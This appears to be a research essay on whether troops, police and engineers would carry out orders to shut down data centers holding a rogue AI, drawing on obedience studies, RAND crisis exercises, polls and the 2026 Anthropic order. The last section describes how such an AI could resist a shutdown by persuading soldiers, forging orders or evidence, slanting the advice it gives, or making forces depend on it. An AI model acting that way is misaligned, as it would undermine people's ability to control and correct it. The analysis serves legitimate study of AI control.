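Experienced officers seem to take one of those norms seriously. In *Polarization versus professionalism*, Hanson and Knuppe (2024) gave the same questions to 137 officers at the US Naval War College and 800 registered voters. In one scenario, a crowd surrounds the Wisconsin state capitol to stop officials from certifying a presidential election. In the other, a week of riots follows a police shooting at a protest over a statue. The researchers randomly described the protesters as Democrats or Republicans, then asked about sending in the Army's 101st Airborne Division with the governor's permission.

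Across the two scenarios, 67% of voters supported sending the Army, but only 23% of officers did, and more than half of the officers strongly disagreed. The deployments would probably have been legal, and the officers supported an armed response to the protesters as long as the police carried it out. Officers with longer service opposed deployment most strongly, but veterans and military families did not share their view. This suggests that the norm against deployment comes from a long career in uniform rather than just from knowing the military well.

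The result suggests sending police rather than soldiers to shut down a data center at home. Military officers who dislike policing civilians might welcome an order to stand back while detectives and technicians disconnected the machines. They might also object less to a job with no crowd. However, Hanson and Knuppe asked whether officers supported the deployment, not whether they would disobey if it went ahead, and an officer who thought it a mistake could still obey.

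The officers' answers hardly changed with the protesters' party, which seems to conflict with the study of cadets. Perhaps officers lose their partisanship over 20 years, or perhaps the cadets revealed more because the list experiment hid their answers. The officer sample is also small enough that it could easily have missed a partisan difference of ten percentage points, and only about 20% of the college's students took part.

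Public support for using troops depends heavily on the job. *I'm from the Government, and I'm Here to Help* (Blankshain, Cohn and Lupton, 2024) reports a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a situation at once to measure how each affects people's choices. The experiment varied the event (a hurricane, a protest by either the left or the right, a possible terrorist attack or a disease outbreak), who responded, whether the responders were armed, and whether they came to keep order or to provide supplies and transport. People generally preferred police or the National Guard to the regular military, and they were less willing to accept intervention after protests than after disasters or terrorism.

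Voters in Hanson and Knuppe's study, by contrast, preferred sending the Army over giving the police assault rifles and body armor. The two results are compatible if people dislike heavily armed police even more than they dislike soldiers. Blankshain and colleagues did not test an AI emergency. Support for sending troops to a data center would probably depend on whether people saw the emergency as something like a terrorist attack or as another political fight.

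In recent polls, public support for using troops varied with the task. In the Reagan Institute's *2025 National Defense Survey* (2025), which questioned 2,507 adults, 55% of Americans supported using the National Guard to help local police with major disturbances and violent crime, according to NGAUS's *Survey*. Using troops at elections is more sensitive. Connecticut Public's *Americans are split on wanting the National Guard to monitor voting* (2026) describes a divided public in March 2026. In the German Marshall Fund's *Survey* in October, sending troops to polling sites had majority support in neither party.

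Soldiers sent to a data center might also meet more suspicion than a few years ago. The share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in the military fell from 70% in 2018 to 41% in 2026 (Seck, 2026, *America’s trust in its military at 8-year low, survey shows*). The German Marshall Fund survey links some loss of confidence to news about domestic deployments and possible abuses of power.

### Knowing an order is illegal and believing it

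The German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, surveyed 2,800 Americans, half of them veterans. Of these, 76% thought it appropriate for a senior military leader to refuse an order that the leader *knew* was unlawful. About three quarters thought that a president should halt an operation that a federal court had found unlawful. More than 80% would hold civilian leaders, military leaders and military lawyers responsible for an illegal operation.

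A smaller majority supported refusal when the person receiving the order was less certain that it was illegal. YouGov's *Military Orders* (2025) asked 1,108 adults what a member of the military should have done about an order that he or she *believed* to be illegal. Between 54% and 58% thought the person should not have followed it, depending on which of the last four presidents the question named. The surveys differ in other ways, including the rank of the person refusing, so certainty may not explain the whole gap. But an officer ordered to destroy a data center would at best believe, rather than know, that the order was illegal, and so could expect less public sympathy than the 76% suggests.

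Respondents applied nearly the same rule to every president but disagreed far more about the facts. Forty percent thought Trump had issued illegal military orders, compared with 14% to 17% for each of the other three presidents. In a dispute over an AI, both sides could likewise agree that soldiers should refuse illegal orders but disagree about whether a particular order was illegal. When six Democratic lawmakers urged troops to refuse illegal orders in November 2025, 46% of Americans approved of the message and 39% disapproved, according to Montgomery (2025), *Americans are more sympathetic to Democratic lawmakers than to Trump*.

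### When two duties conflict

Soldiers ordered to shut down a network that hospitals use might feel bound both to obey their government and to protect the public. Joyce (2021), in *Mixed Messages*, studied a similar conflict in Liberia. In April 1979 the country's president ordered soldiers to fire on people protesting a plan to raise the price of rice. More than 40 protesters died, and resentment over the order contributed to a coup the next year. The United States had been training Liberia's army for 18 years, and it built a new one after the civil war ended in 2003. American trainers taught the new soldiers to respect human rights and to obey civilian leaders.

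Joyce surveyed these soldiers and gave some of them a scenario in which a political leader orders the army to put down protests by force. Those who heard it became less willing to choose between human rights and civilian control, and more concerned with keeping the army united. Soldiers with more American training supported both principles most strongly when the two did not conflict. When the scenario brought them into conflict, these soldiers became less willing to put human rights first and lost more of their support for democratic norms. Joyce calls the evidence preliminary, and a small army rebuilt by foreigners may not resemble others.

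If soldiers elsewhere react in the same way, many of those ordered to shut down an AI would do whatever kept their unit together, without weighing the president's authority against the hospitals' needs. The coordination model would then be a better guide to their behavior than a survey of individual consciences, because soldiers who care most about unity mainly want to know what the others will do.

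American troops have shown a similar loyalty to comrades. According to HuffPost, a Pentagon survey of units with heavy combat experience in Iraq found that fewer than half of the Marines and only slightly more than half of the soldiers would report a member of their unit for killing or wounding an innocent civilian. If so many would not report a possible crime, few would report a comrade for leaving a generator running, and leaders trying to detect shirking could expect little help from inside the unit.

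### Milgram's experiments

Milgram's participants faced no punishment for disobeying, so his results isolate people's tendency to defer to authority, which models of punishment leave out. He ran the experiments in and around Yale University in 1961 and 1962. A volunteer, the "teacher", was told to give another man, the "learner", an electric shock for each mistake in a memory test. The supposed shocks rose in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts, but the learner worked for Milgram and received none. In most versions the learner protested, demanded at 150 volts to be let out, and later stopped responding. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue.

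Milgram changed one feature at a time over about two dozen versions, including these:

| Version | Teachers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room | 26 of 40 |
| Teacher had to hold the learner's hand on a metal plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter gave his orders by telephone | About a fifth |
| Someone else pressed the switch while the participant did a minor task | 37 of 40 |
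| Two fellow teachers refused to continue | 4 of 40 |
| Two experimenters gave contradictory orders | 0 of 20 |

In one version of Milgram's experiment, the participant sat with two fellow teachers who were secretly working for Milgram. One quit at 150 volts and the other at 210, and the experimenter then told the participant to carry on alone. Obedience fell from 65% to 10%. The coordination model explains mass refusal by safety in numbers, but the participants had no punishment to fear, so the two refusals must have influenced them in another way. They may have shown that quitting was possible, or that other people thought the shocks were wrong. In an army, both effects would add to safety in numbers, so one platoon's open refusal to enter a data center could spread faster than the model predicts.

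In the version of Milgram's experiment with two experimenters, both gave the usual orders until 150 volts, then one told the participant to stop and the other said to continue. Of the 20 participants, 18 stopped at that point, one had already quit and one gave a single further shock. Several tried to work out which experimenter was in charge. Of the evidence on obedience, this comes closest to the position of soldiers whose president and legislature disagree about an AI. It suggests that the soldiers would do nothing until the dispute was settled.

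Doing nothing was the merciful choice in Milgram's laboratory, but in a real AI emergency it would leave the machines running. Milgram's two experimenters also had equal rank, whereas an army has a chain of command to settle conflicts between orders. A general who heard a senator contradict the president would normally know whom to obey. The result fits best where the chain of command is in dispute, as in Moscow in 1991, or where two commanders give a unit different orders.

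The version of Milgram's obedience experiment in which someone else pressed the switch suggests that people in the middle of a chain of command will mostly pass an order on. A staff officer who types the coordinates of a data center likewise has a small part in destroying it and sees none of the results. The version in which the experimenter gave orders by telephone suggests that troops may be less obedient to a government that commands from a distance. Some participants secretly gave weaker shocks than ordered while assuring the experimenter that all was well, much as a battalion might cut one power line and report success.

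### Replications and criticisms

Later researchers have found similar levels of obedience, mostly with milder procedures. Jerry Burger, an American psychologist, published a partial replication in 2009. For ethical reasons, he stopped each session at 150 volts, a limit he chose because most of Milgram's participants who passed that point had gone on to the end. Of 40 people, 70% were ready to continue past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's equivalent version. In Poland, Dariusz Doliński and colleagues reported in 2017 that 72 of 80 people pressed the last of ten switches.

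Burger also tested the effect of one person refusing, and his result differs from Milgram's. After watching a fellow teacher quit at 90 volts, 63% of 30 people were still ready to continue, which is not reliably different from the 70% who were ready to continue without seeing a refusal. Reducing obedience may take more than one refuser, or a refusal after the learner has begun to demand his release. A single early refuser might therefore be less of a threat to a government than Milgram's figure of 10% suggests.

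The Dutch psychologists Wim Meeus and Quinten Raaijmakers studied harm without physical pain, which is closer to what soldiers would do to the users of a data center. In the 1980s they told participants to make discouraging remarks to a job applicant during a test that would decide whether he was hired. More than 90% made every remark, though they could see that the remarks were costing him the job. The figure fell to 36% when the experimenter left the room and to 16% when two other participants refused. People seem more willing to do this kind of harm than to give electric shocks, but other people's refusals affect them just as strongly.

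In Milgram's own follow-up questionnaire, only 56% of participants said they had fully believed that the learner was getting painful shocks. Gina Perry and colleagues reanalyzed his records in 2020 and found that those who believed it were more likely to stop, so Milgram's obedience rate probably overstates how many people would knowingly hurt someone. Perry also found from recordings that the experimenter often departed from his script and pressed people harder than Milgram had reported.

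The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think the participants continued because they believed in the research and wanted to help it, not because they were obeying orders. The experimenter had four standard replies to a teacher who objected. The last, that the teacher had no other choice, was the most like an order, and in Burger's replication nobody who heard it continued. If Haslam and Reicher are right, a colonel would do better to persuade soldiers that destroying the AI will protect people than to tell them they have no choice.

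Soldiers also differ from Milgram's volunteers, in some ways that favor obedience and others that favor refusal. They have trained to obey and can go to prison if they refuse, but they know the people beside them, have some instruction in the law and may have hours to think. Minow (2007), in *The Dilemma of the Superior Orders Defence*, a legal study that draws on Milgram's work, concludes that ordinary soldiers are not well placed to prevent atrocities. She expects only small gains from training programs and recommends making legal analysis part of how platoons are commanded.

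### The gap between answers and actions

People are poor at predicting their own disobedience. Before his experiments, Milgram described them to a group of psychiatrists, who expected about one participant in a thousand to reach 450 volts. In a 2012 study, Piero Bocchiaro and colleagues asked students to recommend a clearly unethical experiment to their friends, and about 77% did. When the researchers only described the situation to other students, fewer than 4% thought they would comply.

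A similar gap between what people say they would do and what they do appears among people at work in a real hierarchy. In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown doctor telephone nurses on duty and tell them to give a patient twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses were about to give it when an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the call to 33 other nurses and student nurses, 31 said they would refuse. In 1977, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment with a drug the nurses knew and let them talk to colleagues. Only two of 18 were ready to give the overdose.

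An air crew given the coordinates of a data center would be more like the nurses in the first experiment, with an unfamiliar task and nobody to consult. A battalion waiting outside the building with working phones would be more like the nurses in the second, who had time to consult others, as did the South Korean teams that stayed outside the election commission.

Carpenter has called it "a murkier question" whether the troops in the Massachusetts survey would actually disobey. The laboratory evidence suggests that many who expected to refuse would obey if the order came through normal channels and everyone around them complied. Surveys therefore probably understate obedience when leaders are united. They may overstate it when leaders are openly divided, because respondents answer without having just watched two comrades walk away or a minister resign. In Milgram's laboratory, similar events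 reduced obedience from a majority of participants to a minority.

### Questions about machines

As far as their published descriptions show, none of these surveys asked about destroying infrastructure, shutting down a network or acting against an AI. They also didn't sample police officers, who might be the first people a government sent. Nearly all the questions concern harm to people or troops facing crowds, so applying the answers to a data center requires guessing how much less soldiers mind breaking machines than harming people.

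A survey of this kind would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could describe an order to destroy a data center and randomly vary whether the country's leaders agree about the threat, whether the building is at home or abroad, and whether hospitals depend on it. Because every answer helps measure all three effects, about 800 respondents, roughly the number of troops in the Massachusetts survey, would be enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points for each. A list experiment on shirking would need several times as many respondents to be equally precise, but it might detect behavior that soldiers would not admit to, such as leaving a generator running.

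## Crisis exercises and polls on disagreement about an AI threat

The surveys of troops did not cover AI, but the think tank RAND has had officials and analysts respond to an imagined crisis caused by an AI, and pollsters have asked the public how dangerous AI is. Few of these people would ever have to carry out an order to destroy a data center, so their answers are more useful for judging how a government would come to give the order and how many people would dispute it.

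### The Robot Insurgency exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. Players took the roles of the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

Fifty people took part: 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere, ten current or former government staff, and seven people who held or had held top posts. Nine of the 12 players in the second-to-last run were junior analysts, while everyone in the last run was a current or former official. Several players were military officers or officials, but nobody played the role of a field commander.

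The story opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss what the president should do. A week later in the story, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide, and are taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and their motives are unknown. The players advise the president again.

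Their advice depended heavily on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favored |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Work quickly with China to lock down networks |

The government could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help. It might also have to contradict what it had told its own troops. A sailor who was told that China had killed 26 Americans might hear a week later that an AI had done it and that China was now a partner. The new account would be true, but the sailor would have good reason to wonder whether it would change too.

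The players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, including strengthening the defenses of critical systems, isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots. Soldiers would have less to argue about with such orders. A captain told to cut the cables to a data center would only need to believe that something in the building was attacking other computers, not that it was a rogue AI. But the machines inside would still be running, and a later order to destroy them could revive the argument.

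In all four runs, players doubted that the government could shut down robots, vehicles and infrastructure on a wide scale. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or what to unplug first, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They expected to need help from the companies that build and run the machines, some of them foreign. In one run, players pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the phone and data networks too. If so, the government might not be able to tell whether a battalion that didn't respond had refused its order or never received it.

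### Whether anyone questioned the forces' obedience

Smith and colleagues list seven issues that the players' decisions depended on, seven capabilities the players wanted and five kinds of plan. None of these concerns whether soldiers, police or engineers would carry out a shutdown. The closest item is a request for rules of engagement that set out what troops may attack when the opponent exists mostly in computers. Someone may still have raised the question of obedience during the eight hours of play.

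In two runs, players discussed civilians destroying machines without orders but did not agree on what civilians should do. Some thought the threat might justify asking the public to destroy dangerous machines, much as governments once organized civil defense. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis.

The format made it unlikely that obedience would come up. The players made recommendations to an imaginary president, so nobody had to pass an order down a chain of command or carry it out. They heard as fact that AI agents were responsible, which is what people would dispute if the order were contested. They also all heard the same briefing in the same room. A lieutenant outside a data center would have to decide based on her orders, a rumor from another unit and whatever she had seen on her phone, and she could go to prison for choosing wrongly.

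More realistic exercises with senior officials would still mainly show what those officials would order. In South Korea in 2024, the president, the defense minister and two commanders all wanted troops at the election servers, but people below them delayed the operation. An exercise with only those four would have predicted a quick success.

An exercise would be more informative if it put a battalion commander, a police chief and a data center's chief engineer in separate rooms. The commander might receive the order at 9 p.m. and see a senator deny the threat at 10, while the engineer watched a different news channel. Researchers could repeat the exercise several times, changing only the senator's message. The players would still know it was a game, but they would have to decide whether to act on someone else's order.

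### Reasons to hesitate over drastic measures

The players' ideas for attacking the AI ranged from isolating one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines three of the most extreme measures a government could take against an AI that had spread around the world. Vermeer doubts that any of them would work reliably, and people ordered to carry them out might raise the same concerns.

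A government could explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth, which would send out pulses that damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. The walls of large data centers would probably weaken the effect, but nobody can know by how much without trying it. The pulses could also cripple the power grid that people would need to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake the launch for a first strike and retaliate. Missile crews train to launch without being told why, so they might well obey. The generals and planners who knew where the warheads would explode would have much more reason to object.

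Shutting down the global internet would disrupt power, finance and public safety, and would at best contain the AI without removing it. Vermeer expects that physically disconnecting the internet's exchange points, the buildings where networks join, would take "thousands of people across hundreds of globally distributed sites". Most of these people would be civilians, and many would live in countries that had not agreed to the plan.

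A partial shutdown could survive some refusals. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. If 20 crews each have a 90% chance of complying and decide independently, all 20 comply only about 12% of the time, but at least 16 comply about 96% of the time. A plan to destroy every copy of an AI is much more vulnerable to refusals, because a single one can ruin it. However, a capable AI might find other routes around a partial shutdown, so a technician could reasonably ask why she should cut off hospitals for a measure that might only slow the AI down.

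The third option is to release specialized AI programs that hunt the rogue AI or use up the computing power it needs. This option depends on the fewest people obeying orders, perhaps one team of engineers. But Vermeer calls such programs speculative and warns that people might lose control of them too. Engineers who had just watched one AI escape might balk at releasing another.

Vermeer did not assess local measures, such as cutting the power to data centers. He thinks they would probably be better than a pulse whenever the government can identify its targets, so his doubts don't apply to an order against a single building. His doubts still matter because, if soldiers stall over that fairly modest order, the government might within days be left with only orders that they would have much better reasons to resist.

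### Who could authorize a shutdown

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes that more harmful measures should require higher levels of approval. At the lowest level, a developer isolates a system or shuts down at most one data center. At the next, governments cut networks and close groups of data centers. At the top level, they shut down power and industry, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. These shutdowns would need approval from the highest political level and very strong evidence that the threat was real.

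Gruetzemacher concedes that such strong evidence may not arrive in time. He suggests that if leaders can't reach the people who control infrastructure, those people may need standing instructions to shut it down on their own. This would avoid a refusal by anyone in between, but it would leave the hardest judgment to the people at the bottom of the chain of command. For example, a grid operator who lost contact with the capital would have to decide whether an AI or a storm had cut the line.

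Gruetzemacher prefers automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt stock trading after a sharp fall, for accidents in which AI systems interact too fast for people to follow. These work without anyone having to obey an order. He thinks they would work less well against an AI that is actively resisting, because it would adapt. Governments would need to keep each measure in place until they were sure the AI was gone. Troops and engineers might therefore have to keep obeying orders for weeks, while the harm from the measures grew and people's memory of the danger faded.

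He also argues that leaders will be more willing to approve a shutdown if food, medicine and electricity have backups. Backups should also make the people who carry it out more willing, because a soldier who knows that the local hospital has its own power and paper records has one less reason to delay.

#### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

The United States has already given one contested order that took AI models offline, although it went to a company and concerned misuse by people, not a rogue AI. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on June 12 ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell its users' nationalities, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

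The two sides disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic obeyed, but said the flaw was narrow and exposed only a few minor weaknesses, which other companies' public models could also find. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), it chose to work with the government instead of going to court, and the department lifted the controls on June 30.

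This is some evidence that soldiers and police would obey, since people who believed an order was based on a mistake carried it out the same evening. But they could expect to undo it, and they did undo it 18 days later. Nobody can undo the demolition of a data center, so an engineer or officer with the same doubts would have more reason to ask for time.

Critics of the order mostly objected to how the government had reached it. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States has no trusted, standard way to judge whether a model is dangerous. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that two days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory outside testing of models for several dangers, including loss of control. Published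 test results would also help soldiers, because without them a colonel would have only the president's word and the company's denial to judge whether an AI was dangerous.

The AI Kill Switch Act would make it clearer who can order a shutdown. Under the U.S. House text, the Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before ordering one. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. If troops had to enforce the order, they might do so weeks before a court ruled on it. The bill's sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends, Broadband Breakfast reports. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that the Senate blocked John Kennedy's rival bill in September.

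### Disagreement among experts and company leaders

People who know AI well disagree in public about how dangerous it is. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026, warning that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Amodei then wrote that models were outpacing safety measures, and Giella reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed with him. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, opposed kill switches. He said AI systems had not reached the point where they "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down", and that the debate showed how "nontechnical" some people were. He would rather require companies to monitor their systems.

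Lieu had called his bill "urgent, common sense legislation" (Rozen, 2026, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*). He introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed its agent's break-in at Hugging Face. He and Gates could agree on every detail of that break-in and still disagree about whether anyone could stop the next one.

Other researchers accept that AI is transformative without accepting the most alarming forecasts. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compare it to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to unfold over decades because people and organizations adopt new technology slowly. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic measures, and they mainly recommend making society more resilient. An officer could agree with all of this and still not know whether to obey an order to destroy a particular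 data center.

In November 2026 Americans experienced something like a mild version of RAND's opening scene. Outages disrupted email, air travel and banking, and Giella reports that they increased concern that the expansion of AI could leave institutions vulnerable to cyberattacks or massive outages. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said investigators had found neither a cyberattack nor a coordinated operation by another state. Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official, warned that the next outages might be much worse. If a later government blamed similar outages on a rogue AI, some soldiers would remember that investigators had found no cyberattack behind the earlier ones.

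### What the public thinks

In September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A poll in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) found that eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control, but that respondents had little confidence in either party to manage it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it.

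Americans increasingly oppose data centers as well. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports majorities for both views. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that 61% of 1,320 adults surveyed in the summer opposed a data center near their home, up 12 percentage points from four months earlier. Opinions of AI hardly changed over the same months, so something else about data centers must explain most of the rise.

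AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) describes a June poll of 1,007 likely voters. 57% wanted to keep a data center out of their community when it came with no rules specific to AI, compared with 38% when it came with safety rules. Many people apparently object more to the lack of supervision than to the data centers themselves.

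No pollster is known to have asked whether the government should forcibly shut down or bomb a data center that holds a dangerous AI. The closest question comes from a February survey of 1,976 adults, reported in ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Of those surveyed, 45% opposed using emergency laws to make AI companies comply with the government, and 35% supported it. But the dispute behind the question was over the Pentagon's demand for fuller use of Anthropic's models. Someone who objected to forcing a company to provide its AI might still support forcing a company to switch one off.

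### Whether fear would help or hinder an order

Widespread fear of AI should make an order to destroy a data center easier to accept. Soldiers come from the same public that pollsters survey, so many would already believe that AI can kill people. The neighbors might be glad to see the building close, so the troops would be less likely to face a crowd like the one at the Kolubara mine. The company might not resist much either, since the heads of several AI companies have said publicly that the technology is dangerous.

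But a person can fear AI in general and still doubt a particular alarm. Suppose a battalion of 500 thinks as the public does, so 73%, or 365 soldiers, are concerned about AI. If half of those believe the government about this data center and nobody else does, only about 183 believe it. Most of the other 317 would probably still obey, because soldiers can doubt an order without refusing it. But they would outnumber the 200 refusers who made disobedience safe in the earlier example, and a public quarrel could show each of them how many others had doubts.

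Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI acting alone, according to the researcher quoted by the Quinnipiac University Poll. To a soldier with that worry, an order to seize an AI company's servers might look like a politician trying to capture a weapon. An order to destroy them would look less suspicious, unless they belonged to a rival, because the president could not use them afterward. This difference in suspicion partly offsets the legal advantage of seizing machines over destroying them.

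Because experts disagree about the threat, anyone who objects to the order can cite respected people. A major who thinks the threat is invented can quote Gates, though one who believes in it can quote Amodei. But none of these experts would have examined the machines in question, and their general opinions would probably matter less when the order came than the word of someone who had. If the Director of National Intelligence said that the evidence was weak, that would give soldiers a much better reason to wait than Gates's remarks about kill switches. The government's case would gain just as much if the company's own engineers came out of the building and told the troops that they had lost control of the AI.

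Visible harm would also change what soldiers disagreed about. After 26 deaths in Los Angeles, few would deny that something was attacking the country, but they would disagree about what it was. If an AI had only copied itself and hurt nobody, they would have to take it on trust that it was dangerous. A government that acted early, when destroying one building would be most likely to work, would therefore face more doubt within its forces.

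## Evidence on whether AI could influence or deceive the forces

Soldiers might doubt a true warning about an AI with no encouragement from anyone. A rogue AI could try to add to those doubts, or to interfere with the order itself, in four main ways:

- Persuasion: talking soldiers into opposing the order, or the politicians and public they listen to.
- Fakery: forging orders, or forging evidence about the threat.
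- Advice: slanting what commanders learn from the AI tools they use.
- Dependence: being so useful that the force can't work well without the machines it is told to destroy.

Nobody has documented a rogue AI influencing or deceiving an armed force. The evidence comes from studies in which researchers instructed AI models to persuade people, cases in which people used AI to make fakes, and armed forces' disclosures about their software.

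### Persuasion in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults chatted with AI models about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The chats lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinions by 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points.

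The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point to the effect. Telling the models to rely on facts made them more persuasive but less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers also trained a model small enough to run on a laptop to be about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. So even if soldiers destroyed a rogue AI's data center, a much smaller model could still produce persuasive arguments for it.

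AI models are now more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that elite debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. An officer might therefore compete better with an AI by arguing with soldiers face to face than by typing replies to them, though nobody has tested this.

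Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the study of debaters, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports more durable changes in people's moral judgments, of which they were mostly unaware. How long the effect lasts hardly matters for an order that troops carry out the same night, but it would matter more for engineers who had to keep the machines off for weeks.

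#### Secret persuasion in everyday use

Participants in these experiments were paid to sit through a conversation designed to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for several months. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

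Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved support for a basic income by one percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. One reason for the difference is that basic income seldom came up in the secret persuasion group. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of users in that group never had a conversation that mentioned it.

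That can't be the whole reason, because a passing remark is evidently much less persuasive than a real discussion. On the researchers' broader measure of opinion, the secret arguments had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. Even if all of the secret effect came from the 60% of users who saw an argument, the effect on those users would be only about 0.057, or a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

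A slanted assistant on soldiers' phones would therefore probably change few minds in peacetime. During an emergency, soldiers would ask their chatbots directly whether the AI was dangerous, which would be much more like the open conversation.

A commander could warn the troops beforehand, which takes so little effort that it is worth doing even though the evidence is mixed. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short general warning that people can instruct chatbots to persuade, and found that it helped. According to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot is meant to persuade them reduces its effect, while labeling its text as AI-generated does little. But *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* cites an earlier study in which biased writing assistants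 shifted people's attitudes even after an explicit warning.

### From opinions to disobedience

Changing a soldier's opinion of an AI is very different from making the soldier disobey. None of these participants was under orders or risked prison. Some of the research does measure actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge people to sign real petitions, which required giving a name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

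Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much a version of the AI changed people's opinions and how many petition signatures it produced, so the larger body of research on opinions may be a poor guide to what people would do. They also found that the AI changed the opinions mostly of people who had not supported the cause, but got signatures mostly from people who already did. If soldiers respond similarly, an AI could more easily get reluctant soldiers to act on their doubts than create doubts in willing ones. However, signing a petition takes almost no effort, and the effect was weak for the one task that took some, clicking a screen up to 100 times to raise money.

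Persuading soldiers that an order is wrong might do little to make them refuse it. In the earlier example of a battalion of 500, a soldier who disliked the order refused only if the chance of a mass refusal seemed higher than 70%. Suppose an AI's arguments raise the moral cost of obeying from 3 to 4. The threshold falls to 60%, but a soldier who puts the chance at 20% still obeys. If that estimate stayed the same, the moral cost would have to rise above 8 for the soldier to refuse.

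A false report that the next battalion had refused could work much better, because the soldier might expect a mass refusal and join it without changing their mind about the AI. The persuasion experiments did not test anything like this, so they may not cover the easier way to cause a mutiny.

An AI could also focus on persuading politicians. If it won over one defense minister, who then resigned on television, that might affect more soldiers than thousands of separate chats. But the participants in these experiments were members of the public, many without strong views on the issue. A minister would have advisers, rivals and more at stake, and so might be harder to persuade.

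### Faked orders

On March 16, 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers put a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky on the website of a Ukrainian television channel. In it he appeared to tell Ukrainian troops to lay down their arms. No unit is known to have surrendered because of it. The fake was poor, with a head that didn't match the body and a voice that was too deep. Ukraine's government had warned two weeks earlier that such a video might appear, and Zelensky answered it the same day with a real video of himself.

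Better technology would have fixed the fake's head and voice, but Zelensky would still have been free and able to reply. Soldiers also don't normally take surrender orders from a television channel's website, and they could have asked their own commanders. The fake would have been more dangerous if Zelensky had been out of contact for a day.

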